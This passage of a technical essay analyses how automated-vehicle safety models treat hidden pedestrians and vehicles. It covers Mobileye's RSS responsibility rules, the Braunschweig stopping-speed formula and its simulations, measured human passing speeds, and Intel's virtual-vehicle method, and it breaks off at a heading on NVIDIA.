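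The worst-case assumption requires a vehicle to crawl along a narrow street lined with parked cars, and Mobileye had good reason to call this too defensive. But the claim about 5 m of clearance exaggerates the problem.

### When the car is not responsible

Mobileye did not propose to ignore the hidden child. Instead, it set out when a car that hits one is free of responsibility. A car going unreasonably fast for the speed limit, the weather and the obstructions is responsible in any case. Otherwise it is not responsible if it meets both of these conditions:

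- **Braking.** The car did not accelerate during the response time, counted from the exposure time, and then braked until the collision or until it stopped.
- **Average speed.** Between the exposure time and the collision, the car's average speed was lower than the pedestrian's.

The December 2017 version of the RSS paper has the same rule for residential roads but also requires the car to brake by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. The 2018 paper leaves out this minimum. This probably makes little difference, since a car that brakes weakly will usually fail the average-speed condition.

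Braking is easy to comply with, because the car only has to react correctly once it sees the pedestrian. The limit on average speed, by contrast, constrains the car before anyone appears. Suppose the car is travelling at speed $v$ at the exposure time, keeps that speed for the response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a$. The pedestrian moves at a steady speed $u$ and reaches the car just as it comes to a stop. The car's average speed is its stopping distance divided by its stopping time, so the condition is

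$$\frac{v\rho + v^2/2a}{\rho + v/a} < u$$

Solving for $v$ gives

$$v < u - a\rho + \sqrt{u^2 + a^2\rho^2}$$

With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the car may travel at up to 2.0 m/s (7 km/h) if the pedestrian walks at 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 2.78 m/s, the limit is 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). An earlier impact lowers these limits because the car has less time to slow down. If the collision happens within the response time, the car's average speed is its starting speed, so the limits fall to 5.8 km/h and 10 km/h.

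The limit is therefore higher for a faster pedestrian, and a planner has no way to tell who is behind the parked van. But both averages cover the same period, so the condition means that the pedestrian must have travelled farther than the car. The pedestrian has to travel at least the distance to the car's path before any collision. If the car's full stopping distance is shorter than that, the car meets the condition regardless of who steps out or how fast they move. The December 2017 version includes a lemma with the same purpose, which gives a speed at which a car can never be responsible, based on its position relative to the hidden spot.

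The table shows the highest speeds at which the stopping distance is short enough, again assuming a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², and how long the car would take to pass 100 m of closely parked vehicles at those speeds.

| Pedestrian's distance from the car's path | Highest speed | Time for 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5.7 km/h | 63 s |
| 2 m | 9.9 km/h | 36 s |
| 3 m | 13.3 km/h | 27 s |
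| 5 m | 19.1 km/h | 19 s |

The same stretch takes 12 s at 30 km/h and about three minutes at the worst-case rule's 2 km/h. The responsibility rule achieves Mobileye's goal of safer driving at a reasonable speed on wide streets, but on narrow ones the car still has to go at walking pace.

Mobileye justifies the average-speed condition by arguing that, at impact, the car will probably be either much slower than the pedestrian or moving very slowly along with them. In the first case, Mobileye thinks it would be common sense to blame the pedestrian, and in the second, the harm should not be severe. This argument is reasonable if the pedestrian starts from a standstill. Someone who accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second averages only 0.5 m/s, so a car that meets the condition must have been almost stationary. The argument is less convincing for a child who is already running when the camera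 first detects them. If the car hits the child within the response time, it can be travelling at just under 10 km/h and has not begun to brake. Graubohm and colleagues warn that pedestrians can suffer life-threatening injuries even at fairly low speeds.

Taken literally, the condition also assigns responsibility strangely in some cases. Suppose a car at 19 km/h brakes correctly when a pedestrian appears 1 m from its path, and stops after 5 m. Three seconds later the pedestrian, who was looking at a phone, walks into its side. Under the condition, the car is responsible because it travelled farther than the pedestrian, even though it was standing still when they collided. An earlier version of the RSS paper avoided this by exempting any car at a complete stop.

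### How the rule changed

That earlier version was stricter on the car in other respects. Under it, the car was to blame for any collision with a pedestrian unless the car was at a standstill, the pedestrian was moving faster than a set limit, or the pedestrian hit the side of a car that was hardly moving sideways. A car that drove into a child running at a normal speed was therefore to blame, however well it had braked.

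The December 2017 version, the fourth, relaxed this by introducing the braking and average-speed conditions. It still started from the premise that a child on a residential street has priority and that the car should adjust its speed accordingly. It also distinguished between spaces by what they can hide. A gap between two closely parked cars can hide a child but not a fast car, and a child's maximum speed is much lower.

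The sixth version, from 2018, instead covers the hidden pedestrian with Definition 24, the rule about unreasonable speeds that also covers the car behind the parked bus. The ego vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it, so it does not have to slow down much beforehand.

The same crash can therefore lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a car passes parked vehicles at 30 km/h, and a child running at 10 km/h appears 3 m ahead of the car and 1 m to the side of its path. Both reach the point where their paths cross after 0.36 s. The car is still within its response time, so it hits the child at 30 km/h.

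- Under the December 2017 rule, the car is responsible, because it averaged 30 km/h and the child only 10 km/h.
- Under the sixth version, the car was entitled to assume that no child would run out. It had no time to respond improperly, so it is not responsible.

Only the speed limits in Definition 24, which depend on the place and on who has priority, can reconcile the two. A regulator could set the sideways limit for hidden pedestrians on residential streets at the speed of a running child. The ego vehicle would then have to expect the child and slow to a crawl again. However, the sixth version allows the ego vehicle to assume that there will be no cut-in at all.

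This assumption is also hard to reconcile with how Mobileye describes RSS to the public. According to Mobileye's *AVs and the Drive for Pedestrian Safety*, pedestrians in cities often appear suddenly from between parked cars, and the fourth rule of RSS, on caution where visibility is limited, accounts for this. Mobileye's 2023 article on RSS opens with a driver who has the right of way but proceeds carefully, and is glad of it when an unseen pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. If everybody may assume that hidden pedestrians stay put, that driver had no need to be careful.

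### Do the texts contradict one another?

Graubohm and colleagues say the RSS documents "seem to be contradictory" on this point. Mobileye rejects the worst-case assumption as too defensive, which suggests that a car need not slow down drastically near parked vehicles. Yet to satisfy the average-speed condition, the car may have to drive at less than 10 km/h before any pedestrian appears. The calculations above support their claim about speed, since they give a limit of about 7 km/h at best for a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s.

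The best reply is that the two passages set different standards. The 1 m/s limit is meant to prevent every collision with a running child. The braking and average-speed conditions determine whether a car is responsible for a collision that has already happened. A person can consistently think the first standard too strict and still hold drivers to account under the second. If the hidden person would be 3 m from the car's path, avoiding every collision could mean slowing to 2 km/h, while avoiding responsibility means slowing to 13 km/h.

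This reply clears the 2018 paper of a logical contradiction, but it helps Mobileye less than it might seem to. A human driver can pass parked cars at 30 km/h and accept the small chance of being held responsible for a crash. Mobileye, however, promises that a car applying RSS will never cause an accident. To keep that promise, the car must satisfy the average-speed condition every time, so a rule for assigning responsibility after a crash becomes a speed limit for every trip. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) also presents the model as an example of the standards the industry needs for both accident fault and vehicle safety, so the company can't easily separate the two questions when their answers conflict.

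The reply also doesn't cover the change between versions. The December 2017 rule and the sixth version both address whether the car has met its duty to a hidden pedestrian, but they give different results for the child hit at 30 km/h, so the rule itself has changed substantially. By Mobileye's own standard, the newer rule is acceptable only if human judgement would also clear the car of blame. Many people probably wouldn't clear a driver who passed 1 m from a row of parked cars on a residential street at 30 km/h and hit a child. But as Graubohm and colleagues observe, even prudent drivers seldom slow to a crawl in such places.

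Graubohm and colleagues' more basic complaint is that Mobileye does not disclose the assumptions behind its conditions or how it assesses the residual risk. Mobileye denies that RSS is a system for avoiding liability and says it is meant to hold automated vehicles to the highest safety standards. But a car can meet every condition for escaping responsibility and still hit a child, and the conditions do not show how often that would happen. Graubohm and colleagues' own Braunschweig formula starts instead from the speed at which the car could still stop.

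## The Braunschweig speed limit for passing parked vehicles

The model by Graubohm and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig assumes that every hidden space beside the road that is large enough to hold a person contains one who intends to cross, possibly a child. It calculates the highest speed at which the ego vehicle could still stop for that person, regardless of who would be to blame for a collision. The vehicle must always obey this limit, so engineers can trace each slowdown to a few stated assumptions, which outsiders can dispute.

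### Arriving first or stopping in time

The ego vehicle drives along a corridor about as wide as itself. A parked vehicle stands beside the corridor, and a person may be hidden just beyond its front end. The possible collision point is where the line of that front end, extended across the street, meets the edge of the corridor. In the model, the person can walk straight to this point even if the corner of the parked vehicle is slightly in the way, since many vehicles have rounded corners.

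The limit applies only if the person could reach the corridor before the front of the ego vehicle has passed:

$$\frac{d_O}{v_O} \le \frac{\Delta s}{v}$$

Here $d_O$ is the person's distance from the corridor, $v_O$ is their assumed top speed, $\Delta s$ is the distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the collision point, and $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed. If the condition holds, the ego vehicle must stay below

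$$v_{\sup} = \sqrt{\rho^2 a^2 + 2a\,\Delta s} - \rho a$$

This limit comes from setting the ordinary stopping distance, for a response time $\rho$ and braking $a$, equal to $\Delta s$ and solving for speed. It treats the speed as constant during the response time. Graubohm and colleagues also give a version that allows the speed to vary, but that limit depends on the vehicle's future trajectory.

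With their example values of 1 s and 6.5 m/s², the limits are:

| Distance to the collision point | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 10.9 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 10 m | 6.6 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 5 m | 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) |
| 1 m | 0.93 m/s (3.4 km/h) |

The second formula does not include the pedestrian's speed. A vehicle that keeps to the limit can stop before the collision point however fast the pedestrian moves, and the assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s affects only whether the limit applies.

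That turns out to matter a great deal. A vehicle driving exactly at the limit needs a time of $\rho + v/2a$ to reach the collision point, which is always more than 1 s. In 1 s the pedestrian covers 1.6 m. Anyone hiding within 1.6 m of the corridor can therefore always get there first, and the limit keeps falling as the vehicle approaches. If the nearest hiding place is farther away, there comes a point where the vehicle would arrive first, and the limit no longer applies. Setting the two arrival times equal gives the lowest speed to which the vehicle has to slow:

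$$v_{\text{low}} = 2a\left(\frac{d_O}{v_O} - \rho\right)$$

The table gives this speed for the Braunschweig values and two variations, on a street with a posted limit of 50 km/h. A zero means the limit keeps falling until the sensors can see into the gap.

| Person's distance from the corridor | Walking at 1.6 m/s, 1 s response | Walking at 1.6 m/s, 0.5 s response | Running at 10 km/h, 1 s response |
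|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 6 km/h | 0 |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | 35 km/h | 0 |
| 3 m | 41 km/h | no slowdown | 4 km/h |
| 4 m | no slowdown | no slowdown | 21 km/h |

Lateral distance therefore matters more than almost anything else. With the Braunschweig values, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h does not need to slow down if the nearest hiding place is more than about 3.3 m from its corridor. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work by Nolte that also found lateral distance to be the most important measure against occlusions. They say their formula is mainly of interest where the street or the traffic leaves no room to move over.

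The position of the sensors matters too. As the vehicle draws closer, it sees farther round the parked vehicle, so anyone still hidden must be standing farther back. On a straight road the shortest possible distance is

$$d_O = d_{\text{lat}} + \frac{d_{\text{lat}} + y}{\Delta s + x}\, w$$

where $d_{\text{lat}}$ is the lateral distance to the parked vehicle, $w$ is the width of the hidden person, and the sensor sits $x$ behind the ego vehicle's front and $y$ in from its near side.

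Suppose a vehicle 2.1 m wide passes a parked vehicle at a distance of 1 m, and the hidden person is a small child 0.25 m wide. With a sensor at the front corner farther from the parked vehicle, the limit falls to about 1.0 m/s and then ceases to apply 1.1 m before the collision point. With the sensor at the nearer front corner, where the viewing angle is worse, the limit falls to about 0.4 m/s. A camera behind the windscreen, 2 m back from the front and 1 m in from the side, could miss a child within 1.25 m of the corridor until the vehicle reaches the collision point. The limit then falls to zero, so a vehicle that followed it exactly would never get past. Graubohm and colleagues give a milder warning that using only sensors on the roof or windscreen would make the slowdown even more dramatic.

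### Driving past the campers

The simulations used large campers as the parked vehicles because neither drivers nor sensors can see through or over them. In the first simulation, one camper stood in a 50 km/h street and oncoming traffic left a lateral distance of 1 m. The limit took effect about 20 m before the camper and dropped below 1 m/s for a short stretch. The restriction ended when the front sensor could see past the camper, slightly before the vehicle's front got there.

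Graubohm and colleagues also tried extreme values for everything: a very slow reaction, black ice and a pedestrian who runs like a sprinter. The limit was then well under half the posted speed 50 m before the camper, and fell below 0.01 m/s beside it. (Their model can also reproduce Mobileye's 1 m/s result, if the pedestrian is fast enough.)

In the second, harder simulation, a concept vehicle 2.1 m wide had to pass three campers on a narrow 30 km/h street, and oncoming traffic forced it to within 0.325 m of them.

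| | No occlusion treatment | Example assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit from the formula | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Average speed on the whole route | 8.33 m/s | 4.82 m/s | 1.84 m/s |
| Travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

These figures imply a route of about 140 m. Under the example assumptions, the trip takes 12.3 s longer, or about 4 s per camper, and the vehicle slows to below walking pace at each camper. Under the extreme assumptions, the trip takes four and a half times as long as without any treatment.

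Graubohm and colleagues call the braking extremely uncomfortable. Under the formula, a vehicle following the limit down from 30 km/h has to brake at about 3.7 m/s², more than half of its assumed emergency deceleration. From 50 km/h, it has to brake at 4.4 m/s². It could brake earlier and more gently, but would then lose more time.

A more comfortable rule is easy to write without the guarantee. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a rule-based driver brakes at 2 m/s² to a fixed 4 m/s and holds that speed past the obstruction. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of up to 8 m/s², it needs 3 m to stop, so it may hit a pedestrian who steps out closer than that.

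### What a slow vehicle can still hit

Even the crawling vehicle can hit a person on an icy road. At 5 m from the collision point, a vehicle keeping to the dry-road limit is moving at 3.9 m/s (about 14 km/h). If ice limits its braking to 1 m/s², it reaches the person at almost 13 km/h.

A running child poses a different problem, because the child can reach the vehicle's corridor before a vehicle that would have passed ahead of a walker. Suppose the child is hidden 3.5 m from the corridor of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The formula requires no slowdown, because a walker would arrive too late to be hit. A child running at 10 km/h reaches the corridor in 1.3 s. If the child appears when the vehicle is 20 m away, the vehicle hits them at about 38 km/h, even if it responds and brakes exactly as the model assumes. Children on bicycles or roller skates can be even faster.

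The model also doesn't account for a child jumping out of one of the parked cars, or for people who walk into the side of the ego vehicle. Graubohm and colleagues leave out these side collisions because no speed prevents them, since a person can run into a stopped vehicle. But speed does affect the injuries, so the omission seems a real weakness at larger lateral distances, where the vehicle may pass at 40 km/h precisely because the person would reach only its side.

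### How far the result depends on the campers

Graubohm and colleagues admit that they constructed an extremely difficult case. A roof sensor could see over a small car with a flat bonnet and rule out a hidden person long before the vehicle arrives. A row of small parked cars would therefore delay the vehicle much less than three campers would. Such streets are becoming rarer, though. Agora Verkehrswende warns in *Umparken* (2022) that cars of all classes are getting bigger and that children increasingly emerge unseen from between them.

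The distance of 0.325 m is also unusual, and the vehicle passes this close only because of oncoming traffic. Waiting for a gap in that traffic and then moving over might well delay the vehicle by less than the 12.3 s it loses by squeezing past. This would not help if the street itself is too narrow to move over.

The parameters matter at least as much as the campers. Halving the response time raises the lowest speed from 12 to 35 km/h for a person 2 m away, so faster perception and brakes would save a lot of travel time. Assuming a slower pedestrian has a similar effect. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* tests a planner against a hidden pedestrian who walks at 0.84 m/s, about half the Braunschweig value. At that walking speed, the Braunschweig formula would allow a vehicle to pass at a distance of 1 m without slowing below about 9 km/h. The paper's planner still cut its speed by 65% before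 anybody appeared. The Braunschweig formula is therefore not alone in requiring substantial slowing near parked cars, but its near standstill comes from combining a small lateral distance with a full second of response time.

### How fast people pass parked cars

Human drivers do not keep to this limit. Praburam and Koorey (2015), in *Effect of On-Street Parking on Traffic Speeds*, measured drivers with nobody in front of them on ten streets in Christchurch, New Zealand, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. Where parked cars filled at least 70% of the available space, mean speeds were still 37 to 47 km/h. Comparing streets, they estimated that speeds fall by about 10 km/h between empty and full parking, but the trend fitted the data poorly, especially on narrow streets. They also discarded speeds below 30 km/h as possible anomalies, which would have removed the most cautious drivers, so the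 true averages are probably somewhat lower.

The Braunschweig formula roughly matches how fast people drive on wide streets, but gives much lower speeds on narrow ones. Suppose cars 2 m wide are parked on both sides. On the widest Christchurch streets, about 13.5 m across, a driver keeping close to the middle has nearly 3 m to the side, and the formula allows about 40 km/h. Mean speeds there were 37 to 47 km/h with parking at least 85% full. On a street 8.7 m wide, a car driving down the middle has less than 1.5 m on each side, and the formula would require it to slow almost to a stop. Drivers on streets of about that width averaged 37 to 43 km/h, so people seem not to slow down much when they have less room.

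Drivers may sense the danger without acting on it. In *Quantifying the effect of street design on driving speed on urban roads*, van Eggermond, Schaffner and colleagues (2023) put 54 people in a virtual-reality simulator. On main roads with a 30 km/h limit, parked cars lowered speeds by at most 0.5 km/h, which was not statistically significant. When the participants later saw pictures of the same streets, they said they would like to drive 11 km/h slower where cars were parked. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the pictures had no speed signs and the drivers in the simulator were already going only about 34 km/h.

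In an earlier simulator study with 29 drivers, Edquist, Rudin-Brown and Lenne (2012), in *The effects of on-street parking and road environment visual complexity*, found that people slowed down beside occupied parking bays and moved toward the middle of the road, but not enough to make up for their slower reactions when a pedestrian unexpectedly appeared. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, found that 35 drivers were more likely to slow down or brake early for hazards they could see than for hidden ones. Ordinary driving is therefore a poor guide to what is safe beside parked cars, although it shows how out of place the Braunschweig vehicle would be in today's traffic.

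### How often somebody steps out

Drivers usually do this without a crash because most gaps are empty. Graubohm and colleagues would need to know how many gaps are occupied to quantify the residual risk, and crash statistics do not supply that figure. According to *Unfallrisiko Parken für Fußgänger und Radfahrer*, from the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), parking plays a part in almost one in five urban injury crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, including crashes in which a car door hits a cyclist. For the United States, *Contingent negative variation during a modified cueing task in simulated driving* cites official figures for 2005 to 2009 in which something hid the pedestrian in 13% of pedestrian crashes and 17% of pedestrian deaths. Because these figures are shares of crashes, they do not show how many times a car passes a parked vehicle for each time a person steps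 out.

Knowing how often somebody steps out could settle whether the limit is worth the delay. If slowing down adds 4 s per camper and somebody steps out during one pass in ten thousand, vehicles obeying the limit would lose about 11 hours of travel time for each such event. At one in a million, they would lose more than 1,100 hours. Both rates are invented, and the crash figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

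*Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) uses what the vehicle can see, such as parked cars and other people, to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will emerge. Koç and colleagues tested their controller in simulations with randomly placed pedestrians, which cannot show how often real ones appear. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving a vehicle's driving limits from event statistics and accepted injury rates, and includes a jaywalking pedestrian as one of its cases. This answers the Braunschweig complaint about undisclosed risk quite directly, provided that someone collects the statistics and someone with the authority to accept the rates does so.

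### Changing the street instead

Graubohm and colleagues conclude that their own vehicle's behaviour is not a suitable solution, since it would probably disrupt traffic unacceptably and the vehicle would still hit some people. They argue that streets may have to change so that nobody can step out of hiding directly beside the lane if automated vehicles are to cause far fewer of these collisions without crawling. Otherwise, the public, and not just the developers, would have to agree that some such accidents are unavoidable.

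Cities are already trying the first option at corners by keeping parked cars away from junctions, which is known as "daylighting". Streetsblog San Francisco's *'Hardened Daylighting' Works. Paint Alone, Not so Much* (2026) quotes an analysis of the practice by New York City's transport department. Where the city had installed physical barriers, a pedestrian injury occurred every 3.4 years on average, compared with an estimated 2.3 years without them, which is about a third fewer injuries. Where it had extended the pavement into the street, the interval was 4.7 years instead of 1.4, or about 70% fewer injuries. Signs alone brought no statistically significant benefit.

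The finding about signs is disputed. Streetsblog New York City's *Let There Be Light* (2026) reports that the analysis could not establish whether crashes had happened at the corner with the parking ban or whether a car was parked there illegally, and that the department now plans a new study with a larger sample. The city has promised barriers "or better" at 1,000 or more junctions a year. Streetsblog New York City's *'Whole Lot of Nothing'* (2026) reports that "better" may include traffic signals and stop signs, which would not help a sensor see past a parked van.

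Corners are only part of the problem, because the Braunschweig campers could stand anywhere along a street. German rules keep parked cars 5 m or 8 m from certain places, but Schreiber (2022) considers these distances too short to secure a clear view and wants physical measures because markings do not help. UDV, the German insurers' research group, also calls for more safe crossing places and a safety strip at least 0.75 m wide beside parked vehicles. In the Braunschweig formula, if such a strip increased a hidden person's distance from the corridor from 1.6 m to 2.35 m, the lowest speed would rise from zero to about 22 km/h.

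Removing the parked cars altogether could make streets less safe while people still do most of the driving. SSTI's *Complex urban streets encourage safer driving* (2025) describes a study of 15 cities in which drivers went slower among buildings and faster in open spaces. In *Reassessing On-Street Parking* (2008), Marshall, Garrick and Hansen found the lowest rates of fatal and severe crashes on low-speed streets with on-street parking. Human drivers might speed up because a street looks open, though an automated vehicle that obeys the posted limit would not.

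## Intel's virtual vehicles at the edge of view

The Braunschweig formula covers a person stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. RSS already has a rule for hidden cars, Definition 26, under which any occluded position may contain a vehicle at any reasonable speed. Software cannot check every such vehicle, so a developer has to choose a few to represent the rest. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, Dey and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for choosing them. The team developed it at Intel Labs, the research arm of the company that then owned Mobileye, presented it at a workshop in June 2022 and published a conference paper on it in 2023.

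Intel's software places virtual vehicles at the edge of what the ego vehicle can see and applies the ordinary RSS rules to them as if they were real.

### From free space to a braking limit

The method has four steps:

1. The sensors supply a free-space polygon, an outline of the area that the ego vehicle can see to be empty.
2. The software lays this polygon over a map and divides each lane into visible, hidden and partly visible stretches.
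3. It places virtual vehicles at the borders of the hidden stretches. They point along the lane, and their speeds range from zero to a chosen maximum, such as the speed limit.
4. An RSS check calculates the proper response to each virtual vehicle and restricts the ego vehicle's controls accordingly.

The virtual vehicle belongs at the edge of view because a vehicle farther back, at the same speed, would leave the ego vehicle more room. The most dangerous speed is zero for a hidden vehicle in the ego vehicle's own lane, since a stationary vehicle needs no distance to stop, and usually the maximum for one on a side road.

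A check that compares arrival times has to cover the whole range of speeds a virtual vehicle could have, not just the lowest and highest. Suppose the hidden part of a side road begins 20 m from the point where the two paths cross, and the ego vehicle will reach that point in 3 s. A virtual car at 50 km/h will already have passed, and a stationary one will never arrive, but one at 24 km/h will get there at the same moment as the ego vehicle.

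Because the virtual vehicles follow their lanes, the method leaves out some hidden road users. These include wrong-way drivers, whom Gassmann and colleagues acknowledge as a possible worst case, and children between parked cars, who aren't in a lane.

The RSS check runs as a separate monitor beside the main driving software. This makes the free-space polygon critical, because the software will not place a virtual vehicle in an area that the sensors have wrongly marked as empty. Gassmann and colleagues therefore include a second monitor, which uses simple sensor checks to catch common perception errors.

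Intel's open-source RSS library, *ad-rss-lib*, does not include the method, and its documentation lists occlusions among the parts of RSS that the library leaves out. The library takes a list of road users, works out the proper response to each and combines the results into one set of acceleration limits. A developer could add virtual vehicles to that list without changing the library, but as supplied it protects only against road users that the sensors have already detected.

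### Why a cautious car can be quicker

Gassmann and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated laser scanner determined which vehicles the ego vehicle could see. CARLA's own driving program followed a route at a target speed, and the RSS monitor could override its commands. In a small-town scenario, the ego vehicle had to brake first for virtual vehicles and then for a real one.

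They compared three sets of parameters. The most conservative came from a Chinese standard for intelligent transport systems. The last column of the table shows the stopping distance that the RSS formula gives for each set.

| Parameter set | Response time | Acceleration during response | Minimum braking | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard | 0.2 s | 1.8 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | 31 m |
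| Assertive | 0.1 s | 1.8 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 18 m |
| Very assertive | 0.1 s | 0 | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |

All three response times are very short, whereas Graubohm and colleagues allowed a full second for perception and brakes combined. The very assertive set also assumes braking at more than 1 g, which ordinary tyres can hardly achieve even on dry asphalt, so it is better understood as an experiment than a proposal.

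The assertive car braked later and harder than the one using the Chinese values and, unexpectedly, took longer to get through the town. Gassmann and colleagues conclude that conservative parameters might even make a vehicle more useful in some situations with occlusions.

The likely explanation is that a driver who slows down early for a red light may be moving faster when it turns green than one who brakes at the last moment. Suppose two cars approach a blocked junction at 50 km/h and are 60 m from the stop line. The first plans to brake at 3.6 m/s² and the second at 6 m/s², each as late as possible. If the junction clears after 5 s, the first car is moving at 16 km/h and the second at 10 km/h. Once both have accelerated back to 50 km/h at 1.8 m/s², the first is about half a second ahead.

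This works only if the obstruction clears with time, as when a real car drives away. At a blind corner, the view usually depends on the ego vehicle's position, so waiting doesn't improve it, and a car allowed to assume harder braking can always approach faster. The finding is therefore a good argument against choosing assertive values merely to save time, but it doesn't show that caution generally adds no delay.

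### A bend on the motorway

Gassmann and colleagues also simulated a motorway, where a bend can hide the lane ahead. A virtual stationary vehicle just out of sight forces the ego vehicle to slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see. They tested the three parameter sets, and also the assertive values with virtual vehicles that never go slower than 50 km/h.

Applying the RSS formula to these four cases gives the following top speeds:

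| Assumptions | With 50 m of view | With 100 m of view |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese standard, hidden vehicle may be stationary | 64 km/h | 93 km/h |
| Assertive, hidden vehicle may be stationary | 85 km/h | 122 km/h |
| Assertive, hidden vehicle moving at 50 km/h or more | 98 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Very assertive, hidden vehicle may be stationary | 113 km/h | 161 km/h |

The ego vehicle can go faster if it assumes a higher minimum speed for the hidden vehicle, but this relies on other drivers going at least that fast. It can also go faster if it assumes harder braking, which relies on its tyres and the road surface. If the very assertive car comes round the bend at 113 km/h and can brake at only 8 m/s², it hits a stationary vehicle 50 m ahead at about 55 km/h.

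### How slow might a hidden vehicle be?

IEEE standard 2846 requires developers to make assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but it doesn't set the values. Gassmann and colleagues looked for them in recordings of real traffic. For *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) had filmed motorways at six places near Cologne from a drone and extracted the movements of about 110,000 vehicles.

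In these data, a vehicle was at least 20 km/h slower than the one behind it in no more than 1.2% of cases. Gassmann and colleagues also give the lowest speed to expect of a hidden vehicle ahead at three confidence levels, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of spread around the average. The table lists these speeds and the number of vehicles that would fall outside each level if speeds followed a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The last column shows how far an ego vehicle at 120 km/h would have to see, using the Chinese parameters.

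| Confidence level | Lowest speed to expect | Expected outside the level, out of 110,000 vehicles | View needed at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations (99.73%) | 87 km/h | 297 | 117 m |
| Four (99.99%) | 68 km/h | 7 | 135 m |
| Five (99.9999%) | 20 km/h | 0.06 | 162 m |
| Stationary vehicle, for comparison | 0 km/h | – | 164 m |

The dataset has too few vehicles to support the last speed by direct count. Five standard deviations correspond to about one case in 1.7 million, and the dataset recorded roughly one-sixteenth that many vehicles. Counting only the slow side would halve the figures in the table.

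Counting measurements instead of vehicles doesn't help much. The vehicles were in view for a combined 447 hours, which at 25 frames per second gives about 40 million speed measurements. One in 1.7 million of these is 23 measurements, which a single vehicle produces in less than a second. Such a sample would be some evidence about one driver but very little about how often hidden vehicles are slow.

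A fitted distribution could extend the estimate beyond the data, but the three speeds cannot come from a single normal distribution, because the steps between them would then be equal. The first step is 19 km/h, so the next should lead to 49 km/h, not 20. Gassmann and colleagues do not explain in their slides how they obtained the speeds.

The speeds also cannot be simple percentiles of everything on the road. In *Heterogeneity of Microscopic Congested Traffic Data Based on Drone Measurements*, Dülgar, Menth and colleagues (2019) found a traffic jam in the same recordings, with vehicles moving at 0 to 10 km/h. Even a single vehicle crawling for more than a second would bring a one-in-a-million speed below 20 km/h. Another problem with the figure of 87 km/h is that a slower hidden vehicle is not unusual. About 20,000 of the recorded vehicles are trucks, and Krajewski and colleagues give 80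 km/h as their typical speed.

Gassmann and colleagues may have derived the speeds from differences between leading and following vehicles, or only from certain lanes or traffic conditions. Either would make sense, but a planner could then use the results only in similar conditions. An ego vehicle rounding a bend in the right-hand lane, for example, should expect a truck.

This dataset is also hard to use for rare events because Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., with no night driving or fog. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios for traffic at up to 60 km/h, describes the recordings as useful but notes that more jams and lower speed limits would have been preferable. A vehicle broken down just beyond a bend is about the worst thing the ego vehicle could meet there, and 16.5 hours of fair-weather video give a poor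 estimate of how often that happens.

The doubtful figure of 20 km/h makes almost no practical difference. A vehicle at that speed needs less than 3 m to stop under these parameters, so a designer might as well assume that the hidden vehicle is stationary. Assuming 87 km/h matters more, because it reduces the view needed by 48 m. If that assumption is wrong and a stationary vehicle appears 117 m ahead, the ego vehicle hits it at up to 67 km/h when braking at the minimum of 3.6 m/s², but stops in time when braking at 6.1 m/s². Much of the safety in the 87 km/h assumption therefore comes from the ego vehicle's ability to brake harder than its model requires.

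### OSCAR and the 8 m/s cap

Intel's work was part of SafeADArchitect, a German research project on the overall design of automated vehicles. One of its test scenarios involved a vehicle called OSCAR, which Gassmann and colleagues assumed would brake very gently, at 0.5 to 1.5 m/s². At the lower value, with a response time of 0.2 s, OSCAR needs 32 m to stop from 20 km/h. A car using the Chinese parameters needs about the same distance to stop from 50 km/h.

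OSCAR brakes so weakly that it has little chance of correcting a mistake after a hidden vehicle comes into view. Gassmann and colleagues label the first version of the scenario a collision. In the second version, they added virtual vehicles with a maximum speed of 8 m/s (about 29 km/h).

This cap determines how much clear road OSCAR needs before it may pull out in front of hidden traffic. Gassmann and colleagues assume that other vehicles respond within 0.2 s and brake at 3.6 m/s² or more. A car at 8 m/s then stops within 10.5 m if it does not accelerate before braking. A car at 50 km/h would need almost 30 m. If it came into view 10.5 m from OSCAR and braked at the same rate, it would reach OSCAR at about 42 km/h.

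The 8 m/s cap would be reasonable in a courtyard or on a very slow street, but a driver travelling at exactly 30 km/h, a posted limit on some streets, already exceeds it. The assumed response time of 0.2 s is more worrying. A good machine can react that fast, but most real vehicles behind the corner have human drivers, and no human reliably brakes 0.2 s after another vehicle appears. With the 0.7 s that Shetty and colleagues used for a quick reaction, the car at 8 m/s needs 14.5 m to stop instead of 10.5 m.

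The project later moved toward an explicit limit on risk. In *SafeADArchitect*, Oboril, Schörner and colleagues (2024) describe an architecture that translates possible errors, including wrong assumptions about hidden road users, into driving risks. The vehicle then chooses its behaviour according to how much overall risk is acceptable. Their reason is that existing safety methods make automated vehicles much less usable in crowded cities.

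### NVIDIA's invisible actors

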